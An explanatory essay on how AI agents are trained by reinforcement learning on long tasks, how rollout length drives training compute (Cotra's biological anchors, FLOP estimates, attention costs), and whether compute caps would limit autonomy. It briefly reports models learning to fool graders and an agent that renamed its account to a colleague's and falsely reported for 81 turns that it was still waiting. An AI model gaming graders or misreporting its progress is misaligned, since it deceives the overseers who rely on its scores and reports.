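# Rollout length and the compute cost of training long-horizon AI agents

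## How agents learn from long tasks, and why the cost might matter for regulation

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It reads the task, takes an action such as running a program or editing a file, reads the result, and continues until it submits its work or runs out of budget. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards what scored well. The grader usually scores an attempt only after it ends, so the developer pays for all the computation in the attempt before learning anything from it. Some people infer that agents able to work alone for hours or days will remain expensive to train, and that a legal limit on computation would therefore hold back autonomy even if everything else needed for training were free.

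### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better. A pretrained model has learned a lot about programming, for example, but has had no practice completing a programming job from start to finish.

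Many developers now add a stage in between, called "midtraining." Frontier coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and agent-like material, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor took the open model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then began reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks.

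A model by itself can only produce text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, makes it an agent. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the harness pauses generation, runs the command, adds the output to the model's input, and resumes generation. The overview *Agentic RL* describes this loop in detail. Training also requires an environment for the model to practise in. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions available to the model plus the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a copy of a code repository on a working computer. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or another model that marks the work against a rubric.

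### One coding task, one training step

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) give enough detail in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* to follow a single task from start to finish. They trained an open model with 72 billion weights on problems from SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories. Each task comes with a written issue, a snapshot of the repository, and tests that a correct fix will pass.

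Suppose the issue reports that a date parser crashes on 29 February. The model can run shell commands, search and open files, replace a range of lines, and submit. It finds the parser, writes a short script to reproduce the crash, edits the faulty lines, runs the script again and submits. The harness then runs the tests. If they pass, the reward is 1; if not, it is 0. That whole sequence, from the first token to the final score, is one rollout. The convention is a common one: in *FC-SWE* (2026), too, an attempt starts from the original state of the repository and ends once the verifier has evaluated the submitted patch. Nothing the model does along the way earns anything, and a score of this kind, given only for the final result, is an outcome reward. (Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty when a rollout exceeds a set number of steps.)

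One rollout says little, because there is nothing to compare it with. So the model attempts the same issue ten times. It picks its tokens partly at random, and the ten attempts take different paths. Say three of them pass. The average reward is then 0.3, and the algorithm gives every rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

With three passes in ten, the standard deviation is about 0.46, which gives each passing rollout an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model generated in passing rollouts and lowers it for those in failing ones, in proportion to the advantage and within a limit on how far one update may go. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a clever search and a pointless detour in the same rollout get the same weight. If all ten rollouts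 pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero, and Golubev and colleagues drop such groups from the update.

Repeated over thousands of problems, this works. The model solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, at the start, 20% after a preliminary round of imitation of its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning. (The state of the art has moved a long way since: *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 96% for Claude Opus 5.)

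Other developers use variations of the same method. Cursor also samples a problem, runs a group of rollouts and updates the model based on the quality of the solutions, but it never trains on the same prompt twice. When a rollout exceeds the amount of text the model can attend to at once, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries. *SWE-World* (2026) uses 128 rollouts for each update to the weights, with four rollouts for each of 32 problems. To control cost, the researchers stop any rollout that exceeds 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context or 5,400 seconds.

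### Three meanings of "long"

A rollout needs separate limits on turns, tokens and seconds because these do not increase in proportion to one another. Discussions of "long tasks" also measure length by the time a person would need, and much confusion comes from switching between these units.

The best-known measure of agent progress is based on human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which both people and agents attempted a suite of 170 tasks. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR (2026) stresses in a note on the method's limits that it estimates how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion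 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. In a long task, each fix exposes the next problem, so the work has to be done in sequence.

The task horizon captures that idea more directly. It is the number of dependent steps between the start of a task and the point where success can be judged. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats the horizon as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. An actual attempt can be much longer than the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. It also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated company where a repository was. The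 agent renamed its own account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the only two changes it made to the outside world were wrong.

Rollout length is the number of tokens the model generates and reads in one attempt. It can grow faster than the number of turns. In *Interlock* (2026), attempts at a new set of synthetic tasks averaged 84,293 tokens and about 28 turns, compared with 14,940 tokens and 12 turns for an earlier set called ClawGym. Turns roughly doubled, while tokens rose more than fivefold. Wang and colleagues cite runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple.

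Elapsed time is a poor guide to how much computation agents use. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) points out that it combines the speed of the model with the running time of the evaluator and the overhead of the system, and that several agents working in parallel can use far more computation in an hour than one.

A hypothetical agent generates 100 tokens a second. It works on a job that takes a specialist about eight hours, such as speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations onto a graphics processor.

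| What happens | Tokens generated | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a good solution early; ten test runs take a minute each | 60,000 | 20 minutes |
| The same work, but each test run takes 45 minutes | 60,000 | about 7 hours 40 minutes |
| The agent goes astray and rewrites the program many times; test runs are short | 3 million | more than 8 hours |

The figures are invented, but the spread is realistic. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in a single pass. Yet in *From Memory to Guide* (2026), 78 runs of coding agents on demanding development tasks averaged more than 4.3 hours, and the longest exceeded twelve. All three rows of the table describe "eight-hour tasks" in METR's sense. Two of them take about a working day by the clock, but one of those generates fifty times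 as many tokens as the other, and the compute needed for training depends on the tokens rather than the hours.

### Compute caps and the question of autonomy

A model performs a large number of multiplications and additions for every token it reads or generates. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and training compute is usually measured as the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A compute cap is a legal or agreed upper limit on that total.

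In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that societies should build what he calls Tool AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The four measures on the Keep The Future Human site include hard limits on the computational power of AI systems, enforced through law and hardware. Aguirre defines AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from the combination. He would still allow systems that are brilliant but narrow, or capable but dependent on a person at each step.

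For anyone who holds this view, a cap's effect on autonomy is a separate question from its effect on general ability. A cap limits how large a model can be and how much data it can learn from, so it would hold down breadth and intelligence. It is less clear that it would stop a developer from training a modest, permitted model to pursue a goal unsupervised for a week. Developers would have an incentive to try. Aguirre himself expects, in Keep The Future Human, that companies under a cap would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised.

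In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre sketches a way to count the compute behind a model's output. The count includes the computation used to prepare the model's data and train it, traced back recursively through any other AI models that contributed. Rollouts generated for reinforcement learning would therefore be included, so a cap on the total would restrict training for long-horizon skill if that skill requires a great many FLOP.

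Restricting training environments looks much harder than restricting chips. Inspectors can count chips and customs officers can stop them, but environments are software, so anyone who has a copy can make another. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually sells for $200 to $2,000, and vendors often sell the same one to several laboratories. Coding tasks are built from public code, and models now do much of the conversion. Researchers used the automated pipeline in *CodeMidas* (2026) to build 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases. RepoFactory, the pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, produced 10,159 environments in which an agent must rebuild an entire software project from a written specification. Half of the original projects have 4,200 lines of code or more. A construction agent writes the specification and revises the task, and an automatic check requires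 that the original code get full marks and an empty workspace get zero.

Good environments are still scarce. The people Barber and Denain spoke to complained that models learn to fool graders and that quality is hard to maintain as the number of environments grows. But the scarcity comes from the skill and effort needed to build good environments, which a government can hardly ration, and it may not last. A case for compute caps that relied on it would be fragile. The important question is whether compute would still limit a developer who had unlimited excellent environments for free.

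### The argument, premise by premise

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, gave an early and plain version of its first half. As tasks lengthen, he wrote, rollouts must lengthen too, and an agent learning office work on a computer might have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had done the job. Patel was forecasting the pace of progress and had no regulation in mind. Extended to compute caps, the argument runs:

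1. A useful training signal needs a finished attempt.
2. Longer tasks need longer attempts.
3. The number of attempts needed does not fall enough to compensate.
4. No cheaper training teaches the same skill.

Therefore a compute cap limits long-horizon autonomy, even where environments are free and excellent.

A rough formula shows how the premises fit together:

compute for reinforcement learning ≈ number of rollouts × tokens per rollout × FLOP per token

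Under Premise 1, developers can't save compute by stopping a rollout early and scoring what the agent has done so far, because an outcome reward, as in the training step above, gives no score to half a rollout. Premise 2 concerns the middle term and is a claim about tokens, though people often argue for it from human hours or elapsed time. For example, RepoFactory's developers avoided testing candidate tasks with full rollouts because each one can involve extensive implementation work, which raises the cost and delays the next revision.

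Premise 3 is about the first term, and it can hold even if long tasks take no more attempts to learn than short ones. If rollouts become ten times as long, the compute cost stays level only if a tenth as many are enough. It rises tenfold if the number stays the same, and a hundredfold if ten times as many are needed. Those who expect the number to rise argue that success is rare on long tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SPROUT* that a minor error can invalidate an entire rollout in long software tasks, which leaves few successful attempts to learn from. Chen and colleagues add that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

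Under Premise 4, developers can't get around the formula, because no alternative to practising a long task trains an agent to manage it with substantially less compute. The alternatives include training on short tasks and gradually lengthening them, splitting a long task into parts and scoring each part, training only on short tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to long ones, and midtraining on records of earlier agents' work.

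## Horizon length in the biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra took a more quantitative approach to the problem behind Patel's worry about two-hour rollouts. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, which Epoch AI's summary defines as one whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to the model's size and then asked how much experience the model would need. That amount depends heavily on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that accompanied the release.

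### The formula and its units

For a model built like current neural networks, Cotra's formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs, in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per effective horizon.
- P is the number of parameters, another word for weights.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × P^α is the number of effective horizons, or data points, that training requires.

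A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is three or four words, however fast the hardware is. By this measure, the 84,000-token attempts in *Interlock* last roughly five to seven subjective hours.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the original definition of effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. This depends partly on how long an action takes to have its consequences. Cotra also lists how rarely the true score arrives, how noisy or biased any substitute score is, how much luck affects the outcome, and whether some rare situations matter a great deal.

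H can therefore be longer or shorter than a rollout. In the date parser example, the model tried to fix the bug ten times. If it takes all ten attempts to tell whether a change to the weights helped, the effective horizon is ten rollouts long. If useful feedback arrives after every command, the horizon may be a small fraction of a rollout.

One reader of the draft complained that the units were inconsistent, because the effective horizon is defined as an amount of data, Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, and the formula uses subjective seconds per sample. The units cancel to leave FLOP if an effective horizon is a batch of experience just large enough to be informative, and H measures the batch's size by the time a person would need to take in the same data. But this conversion assumes that there is a sensible human rate for taking in every kind of data. Prose has such a rate, but it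 is less obvious what the rate should be for ten thousand lines of output from a failed build, which a person would mostly skip.

Cotra's formula has the same structure as the rough one for reinforcement learning. F corresponds to the FLOP per token, H to the tokens per rollout, and K × P^α to the number of rollouts. Because K × P^α does not contain H, a model of a given size needs the same number of data points under the formula whether each one lasts a second or a year. The formula therefore assumes premise 3, that the number of attempts does not fall enough to compensate for their length, and cannot be used to establish it.

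The assumption is plausible in an artificial case. If somebody inserts a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game, the model must process twice as much data to learn the same thing, and training should take about twice as much compute. Real tasks are more complicated, and in a later experiment in a toy setting, only part of the data requirement grew with the horizon.

### Learning to learn a video game

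As a small example, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. A person needs hours of play to get good at a new game, and she took one subjective hour as the effective horizon, so H = 3,600 seconds. She chose a model size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and F = 10^11. The constants are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

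Number of data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10

Training compute: 6.5 × 10^10 × 3,600 × 10^11 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

(Cotra's printed line has 10^11 in the place of the parameter count, which would give about 4 × 10^26. Her stated result, about 2 × 10^25, follows only from the 3 × 10^9 parameters she gives just before.)

At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run would cost a little over $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that was good at learning video games. The model would need 65 billion one-hour lessons, or more than seven million years of play.

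The cost scales linearly with H. If one minute of play were enough to compare two versions of the model, the cost would fall to about $4 million. If the comparison took a 40-hour week, the cost would rise to about $9 billion for the same small model.

### Seconds, hours or years

Cotra's central estimates for the transformative model are about 3 × 10^14 parameters and 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is ten times her central estimate for the brain. She considered any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the possibilities into three hypotheses. The last column gives the weights that Epoch AI reports.

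| Hypothesis | Range of H (subjective time) | Middle of the range | Median training FLOP | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 20% |

(Cotra gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, which must be a slip, since she says all three ranges span a factor of a thousand.) The remaining 35% went to other biological comparisons and to the possibility that every estimate was too low.

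The three hypotheses share the same assumptions about F, P, K and α. Changing only the horizon raises the median from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, or seven orders of magnitude. The formula accounts for six of the seven, because a year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds. The medians don't match the formula exactly because they come from wide probability distributions, not from multiplying the middle values together.

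In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a model of this size on tasks that take days, weeks or months per attempt would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. If training autonomous models really cost that much, a compute cap would hardly be necessary. If the horizon length H is short, it adds comparatively little to the cost of building a very large model, and a cap would limit autonomy only by limiting the size and general ability of models.

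### Why Cotra expected long horizons

Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable human labour. For example, a customer service call lasts a few minutes, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. Routine programming looked similar to her.

She argued that a transformative model would also need to learn about as efficiently as a person does, because it would have to master new jobs or fields of research that its training had not covered. Standard training is far less efficient than that. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, whereas the AlphaStar system trained on 400,000 subjective years of the game. GPT-3 processed the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every language-based job. Researchers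 had used the same basic method of adjusting weights for decades without dramatically improving its efficiency.

Cotra therefore expected developers to turn to meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. This makes feedback slow, because a developer has to let two similar models learn something to tell which one learns better, and a complex skill takes a long time to learn.

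Cotra based her starting estimate of the effective horizon length on evolution. Natural selection seems to have improved animals' ability to learn over generations that lasted several months or years, so she used an effective horizon of the same length as her "naive" default. The analogy applies only to the length of the feedback loop. She estimated separately that training would take about 10^41 FLOP if it had to match all the computation that evolution performed.

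I would be wary of leaning on the analogy even so.

Natural selection could act only on survival and reproduction, while a developer can give a model a new game and score it the same afternoon. Cotra's own example needed an hour of feedback rather than a mouse's lifetime.

She described two forms that training over such horizons might take. Populations of agents could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time. Or a model could spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then give feedback on the result. The second form is an ordinary rollout with an outcome reward, but much longer.

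Cotra also gave reasons why H might be much shorter. People could reward actions they expect to lead to good results later, and models could imitate experts or build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning. Skill on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and long-range behaviour might be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Some valuable work has natural feedback within hours or days, and in some tasks the agent acts only at the beginning and a simulation that needs little compute can run the rest. She thought such methods were more likely to bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, since developers would first have to build the tools and gain experience. She was also unsure how to average the horizons of a model that needs both quick and slow skills.

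This part of the forecast was the most contentious among its technical reviewers, according to Karnofsky. Some of them expected the most important tasks, and perhaps all tasks, to take little compute to practise. For example, Karnofsky suggests that a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating that step, without a million tries at essays. He thought Cotra's treatment erred on the side of overestimating the compute needed to practise tasks.

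### Can anyone measure a horizon?

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI examined whether a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it. In the version he considered, compute depends on the horizon and on model size, with an exponent that is the same for all tasks. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in less than a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. These horizons differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, so under this hypothesis the compute should differ by as much for models of equal size.

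Villalobos's conclusion, which he called weak, was that nobody can use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. One option is to train many models on a task and fit a curve to the results, but the published exponents often differ widely, and he suspects that many are wrong even though world-class teams ran the experiments. The most careful measurement for language models, Chinchilla, gave an exponent of 1, where Cotra had used 0.8. The other option is to think about the task and guess. Somebody learning to run a company probably gets most of the relevant feedback long before the annual results, so a guess based on the whole task will tend to be too high. Nobody knows how to divide such a task into feedback loops and decide how much each one matters.

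Developers can do most of the training on short tasks and add a small amount of data from the long task. Anyone who applies the long horizon to all of the training will therefore overestimate the compute.

Villalobos thought the hypothesis might still hold for direct training, without help from other tasks or extra rewards along the way. There is some theoretical support for this in reinforcement learning, where longer horizons make each estimate of how to adjust the weights noisier. He also proposed applying the formula separately to each phase of training. In Cotra's terms, with n for the number of data points in a phase, that would be:

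training FLOP ≈ F × (H₁ × n₁ + H₂ × n₂ + …)

Pretraining has a horizon of one token, while later training on human ratings has a longer one. Villalobos had not tested this approach, but it suits how developers now train agents, in successive stages.

It also shows how much the training compute depends on the number of long attempts. If the small video-game model were trained on tasks that last a subjective day, ten thousand attempts would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, which is trivial. The 65 billion attempts that Cotra's formula calls for would take nearly 6 × 10^26. In his replies to readers, Villalobos leaned towards shorter horizons, because researchers had already turned many long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems.

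### What happened to the forecast

In 2020 Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. Two years later it was around 2040, and her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) attributes part of the change to horizon length. Her earlier median for H was several subjective hours, largely because of meta-learning, but she now thought that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently. They might only need to automate most AI research and engineering, which seemed possible with short-horizon training and would speed up the development of everything else.

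Cotra also added a hypothesis called "GPT-N", under which training takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is close to one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds in the middle of the short-horizon range. She still expected some additional reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than the original training run.

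Cotra lowered her estimate of the horizon length, H, mainly because she had picked a nearer goal with quicker feedback. In two years she had seen little evidence that developers could do meta-learning with less compute than she had assumed. A developer who wants an agent to run month-long projects in an unfamiliar business therefore can't simply use the lower estimate.

Other inputs changed too. In 2020, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated. The Chinchilla result had the opposite effect on the forecast, because it meant a model of a given size needed more data than she had thought.

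According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, most forecasts by 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributes most of the original error to underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

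More computation and better methods together produced a 10.7-fold improvement each year, compared with the 3.6-fold improvement the forecast implied. That error compounds to more than 200-fold after five years. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

None of this requires a different value of H, so a forecast that turned out too late is poor evidence that Cotra overestimated the horizon. The two kinds of error overlap a little, because a training method that shortens the feedback loop would also count as algorithmic progress.

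Alexander thinks that all three horizon hypotheses were off by at least a factor of ten, but that this hardly mattered, because the most plausible case, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, lies near the average of all the anchors, and removing the others barely changes the forecast. He considers the seconds-long horizon refuted, because METR's results show that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours.

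That last step mixes up two measures, which AI Futures Project notes are defined differently. METR's time horizon describes the tasks a trained model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon describes the feedback needed to train it. A model that learned mostly from next-token prediction and short exercises but could still do a day's work would be evidence for short effective horizons. METR's results can refute short effective horizons only if a model needs day-long feedback in training to do day-long tasks, which is the point in dispute.

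AI Futures Project uses Cotra's idea to explain why models were worse at long tasks than short ones. It guesses that perhaps 90% of training was next-token prediction and 9% was simple coding problems and short essays. It argues that a developer can't have a model finish a billion video games, partly because there aren't that many and partly because, at ten hours each, they would take ten billion hours. This is a good explanation of why long practice is scarce, but it doesn't establish how much long practice a model needs once it is good at short tasks.

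In March 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, revised her forecast for AI time horizons. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she guessed more than 100 hours.

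Cotra also doubted that the required horizon keeps growing with the size of a project. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month's work splits up fairly well, and most projects that take years consist of shorter ones. If long projects could always be fully split up, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and no developer would need to train on a year-long rollout. Cotra thinks they probably can't always be. Dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without seeing the whole might itself be a two-month task.

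## What one long rollout costs

Cotra thinks agents can divide most long projects into shorter ones, but a part that takes a person 80 hours may still need a long rollout. The compute for one rollout is fairly easy to estimate because most of it is usually used to multiply numbers by the model's weights. Money and clock time are harder to estimate because the chips in a training run are idle much of the time.

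### Eight operations per weight per token

To process a token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total. Reading or writing one token therefore takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active weights, meaning those used for that token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion weights but only 32 billion active ones, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, so counting all its weights would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold.

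Learning from a token costs more than producing it. The training software runs the token through the model again, for another 2N, and then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4N. For a rollout of T tokens:

FLOP per rollout ≈ 2NT (generation) + 6NT (training) = 8NT

T includes what the agent reads as well as what it writes. The model has to process the output of a failed test, for example, in both stages, even though it doesn't learn to imitate that output. The text an agent reads often makes up most of the rollout. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who were looking for ways to shorten deep-research rollouts, report that web pages and other tool responses make up about 70% or more of the tokens.

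Some methods use more than 8NT of compute. If the algorithm compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, the copy must also process every token, which adds 2NT. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes training with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward. The critic starts from the same base model as the agent, so it roughly doubles the compute. Developers save a little compute when they drop a group of rollouts that all passed or all failed, as Golubev and colleagues did, because those rollouts then use only the 2NT for generation.

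Now take a hypothetical developer whose model has 10^11 active weights. Each update uses 256 tasks with 16 rollouts for each, and training takes 1,000 updates. If a rollout averages one million tokens, then:

Number of rollouts: 256 × 16 × 1,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^6

FLOP per rollout: 8 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 8 × 10^17

Total: about 3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the total is about 3 × 10^22, and at 10 million tokens it is about 3 × 10^25. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of any real run. A model with a tenth of the active weights would need a tenth of the compute.

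The number of rollouts and their length are the assumptions that matter most. The example uses 4.1 million rollouts in all three cases, although nobody knows whether longer tasks need more attempts or fewer. The length is uncertain too, partly because published token counts measure different things. An agent's software sends the whole history back to the model at every step, and some counts include the history each time. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) cites AgencyBench, a set of realistic tasks that take agents an average of one million tokens and 90 tool calls. That average would seem to support the middle case if each token was counted once, but if the repeated history was included, the underlying rollout might have only about 22,000 tokens.

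Other token counts probably leave out input tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists 14,286 tokens, 33 steps and a cost of $0.44 for an average benchmark task. At Cursor's output price, those tokens would cost less than four cents. The remaining 40 cents would buy about 800,000 input tokens, which is plausible if the model receives its growing history again at each of the 33 steps.

Rollouts can also get longer during training. In *EARL*, Tan, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play noughts and crosses with a limit of 8,192 tokens per game. A game took only about three turns, but the model wrote more and more each turn and was hitting the limit by the thirteenth update. The cut-off games produced bad training data, and learning collapsed after the fifteenth update. Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lengthened some research rollouts to more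 than 256,000 tokens. Cursor discouraged this growth in Composer 2 by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. The penalty rises quickly at first and then flattens out, so an extra step reduces the reward more on an easy task than on one that needs hundreds of tool calls.

### Attention and long contexts

The 8NT estimate leaves out attention, in which every layer of the model compares each new token with each earlier token in its context and combines information from the relevant ones. A token near the end of a rollout must be compared with far more tokens than one near the start.

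In a model with L layers that are each d numbers wide, a token with t tokens before it needs about 4dt operations per layer. The average t is half the length of the rollout, so generation takes about 2LdT² operations for attention, and training takes three times as many. Altogether:

FLOP per rollout ≈ 8NT + 8LdT²

Suppose the example model has 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, which is about right for a conventional model with 10^11 weights. The two terms are equal at N / (Ld) = 125,000 tokens. Attention adds only 8% to a 10,000-token rollout, but at one million tokens it costs eight times as much as everything else. (In a mixture of experts, which has fewer active weights for its width, attention takes over sooner.)

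| Tokens per rollout | Weights only (8NT) | Full attention to the whole rollout | A fresh context every 125,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 1 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 10 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

The figures in the third column apply when the developer uses a cache, which stores the intermediate results from each token that later tokens will need. Without a cache, the model would have to process the agent's entire history again on every turn. In a rollout with 50 equal turns, it would process about 25 times as many tokens during generation, which would raise the total before attention from 8NT to about 57NT. Even with a cache, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the squared term remains.

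Model designers can reduce the squared term. DeepSeek's newer models merge the stored results of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Some layers merge small groups and read only a limited number of entries for each new token, while others merge much larger groups and read every entry. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more active weights than DeepSeek-V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs 27% as many FLOP per token and 10% as much memory for the cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

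Summaries like the ones Composer 2 writes help more with very long rollouts. If the agent continues from a short summary every 125,000 tokens, no token attends further back than that. The attention compute per token then stays the same however long the rollout becomes, and the total grows in proportion to T, as in the last column. But a summary may omit something the agent needs later.

Yang and colleagues tried a cruder version for research agents. They split each training rollout into short chunks, and at each boundary they kept only the question, the original plan and the last few turns of reasoning. They discarded all the raw tool responses, arguing that the model's reasoning already included what was useful from them. Training was about twice as fast as with full 128,000-token rollouts, and the results were nearly as good. They tested this on only one kind of task, and old web pages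 may be unusually easy to do without in that task.

Summaries and helper agents can also duplicate work, because they turn a rollout into a tree of branches that share the same beginning. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to lay out the whole tree as one training sequence, so the model processes each shared part only once.

With these methods, the compute needed for a long rollout rises roughly in proportion to its length. Developers already know how to avoid growth with the square of the context length, which undermines any argument for compute caps that relies on it.

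### Idle chips and slow environments

FLOP totals don't measure how long training takes. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks with 32 Nvidia H800 chips. Each update took 366 seconds on average. Generation accounted for 54% of that time, training for 23%, and starting the environments for 15%.

By the 8NT estimate, generation should take a quarter of the arithmetic and training three quarters. If all the chips served both stages, they did arithmetic about seven times as fast during training as during generation. Generation is slower because the model writes tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch weights and cached results from memory. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process many tokens at once.

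Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pretraining because chips run further below their peak speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. Its appendix uses a lower range of 1% to 10%.

Excluding attention compute, the million-token example would take about nine million chip-hours on H800s running at 10% of peak speed. At the article's prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would cost $14 million to $28 million. At 1% of peak speed, it would cost ten times as much. Both runs would use the same number of FLOP, so a compute cap would apply equally to both.

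*Agentic-DPO* (2026) reports that, on a customer-service benchmark, an update with reinforcement learning took 13.6 times as long as one that only imitated existing examples. For the same number of tokens, the ratio in FLOP would be 8 to 6. Part of the gap may come from extra tokens, since reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each task.

Running environments takes time and machines but adds few FLOP. In Gao and colleagues' tests, updates with environment failures took 513 seconds on average, and starting the environments took 78% of the rollout time. In their production system, about one update in ten had such failures until they stored copies of the environments closer to the machines that ran them. During Composer 2's training, each coding environment had its own virtual machine, with a browser and a graphical desktop if needed. Cursor's platform can manage hundreds of thousands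 of these machines in a single cluster. The platform also saves snapshots of their memory so that a long rollout can resume after a crash instead of starting over.

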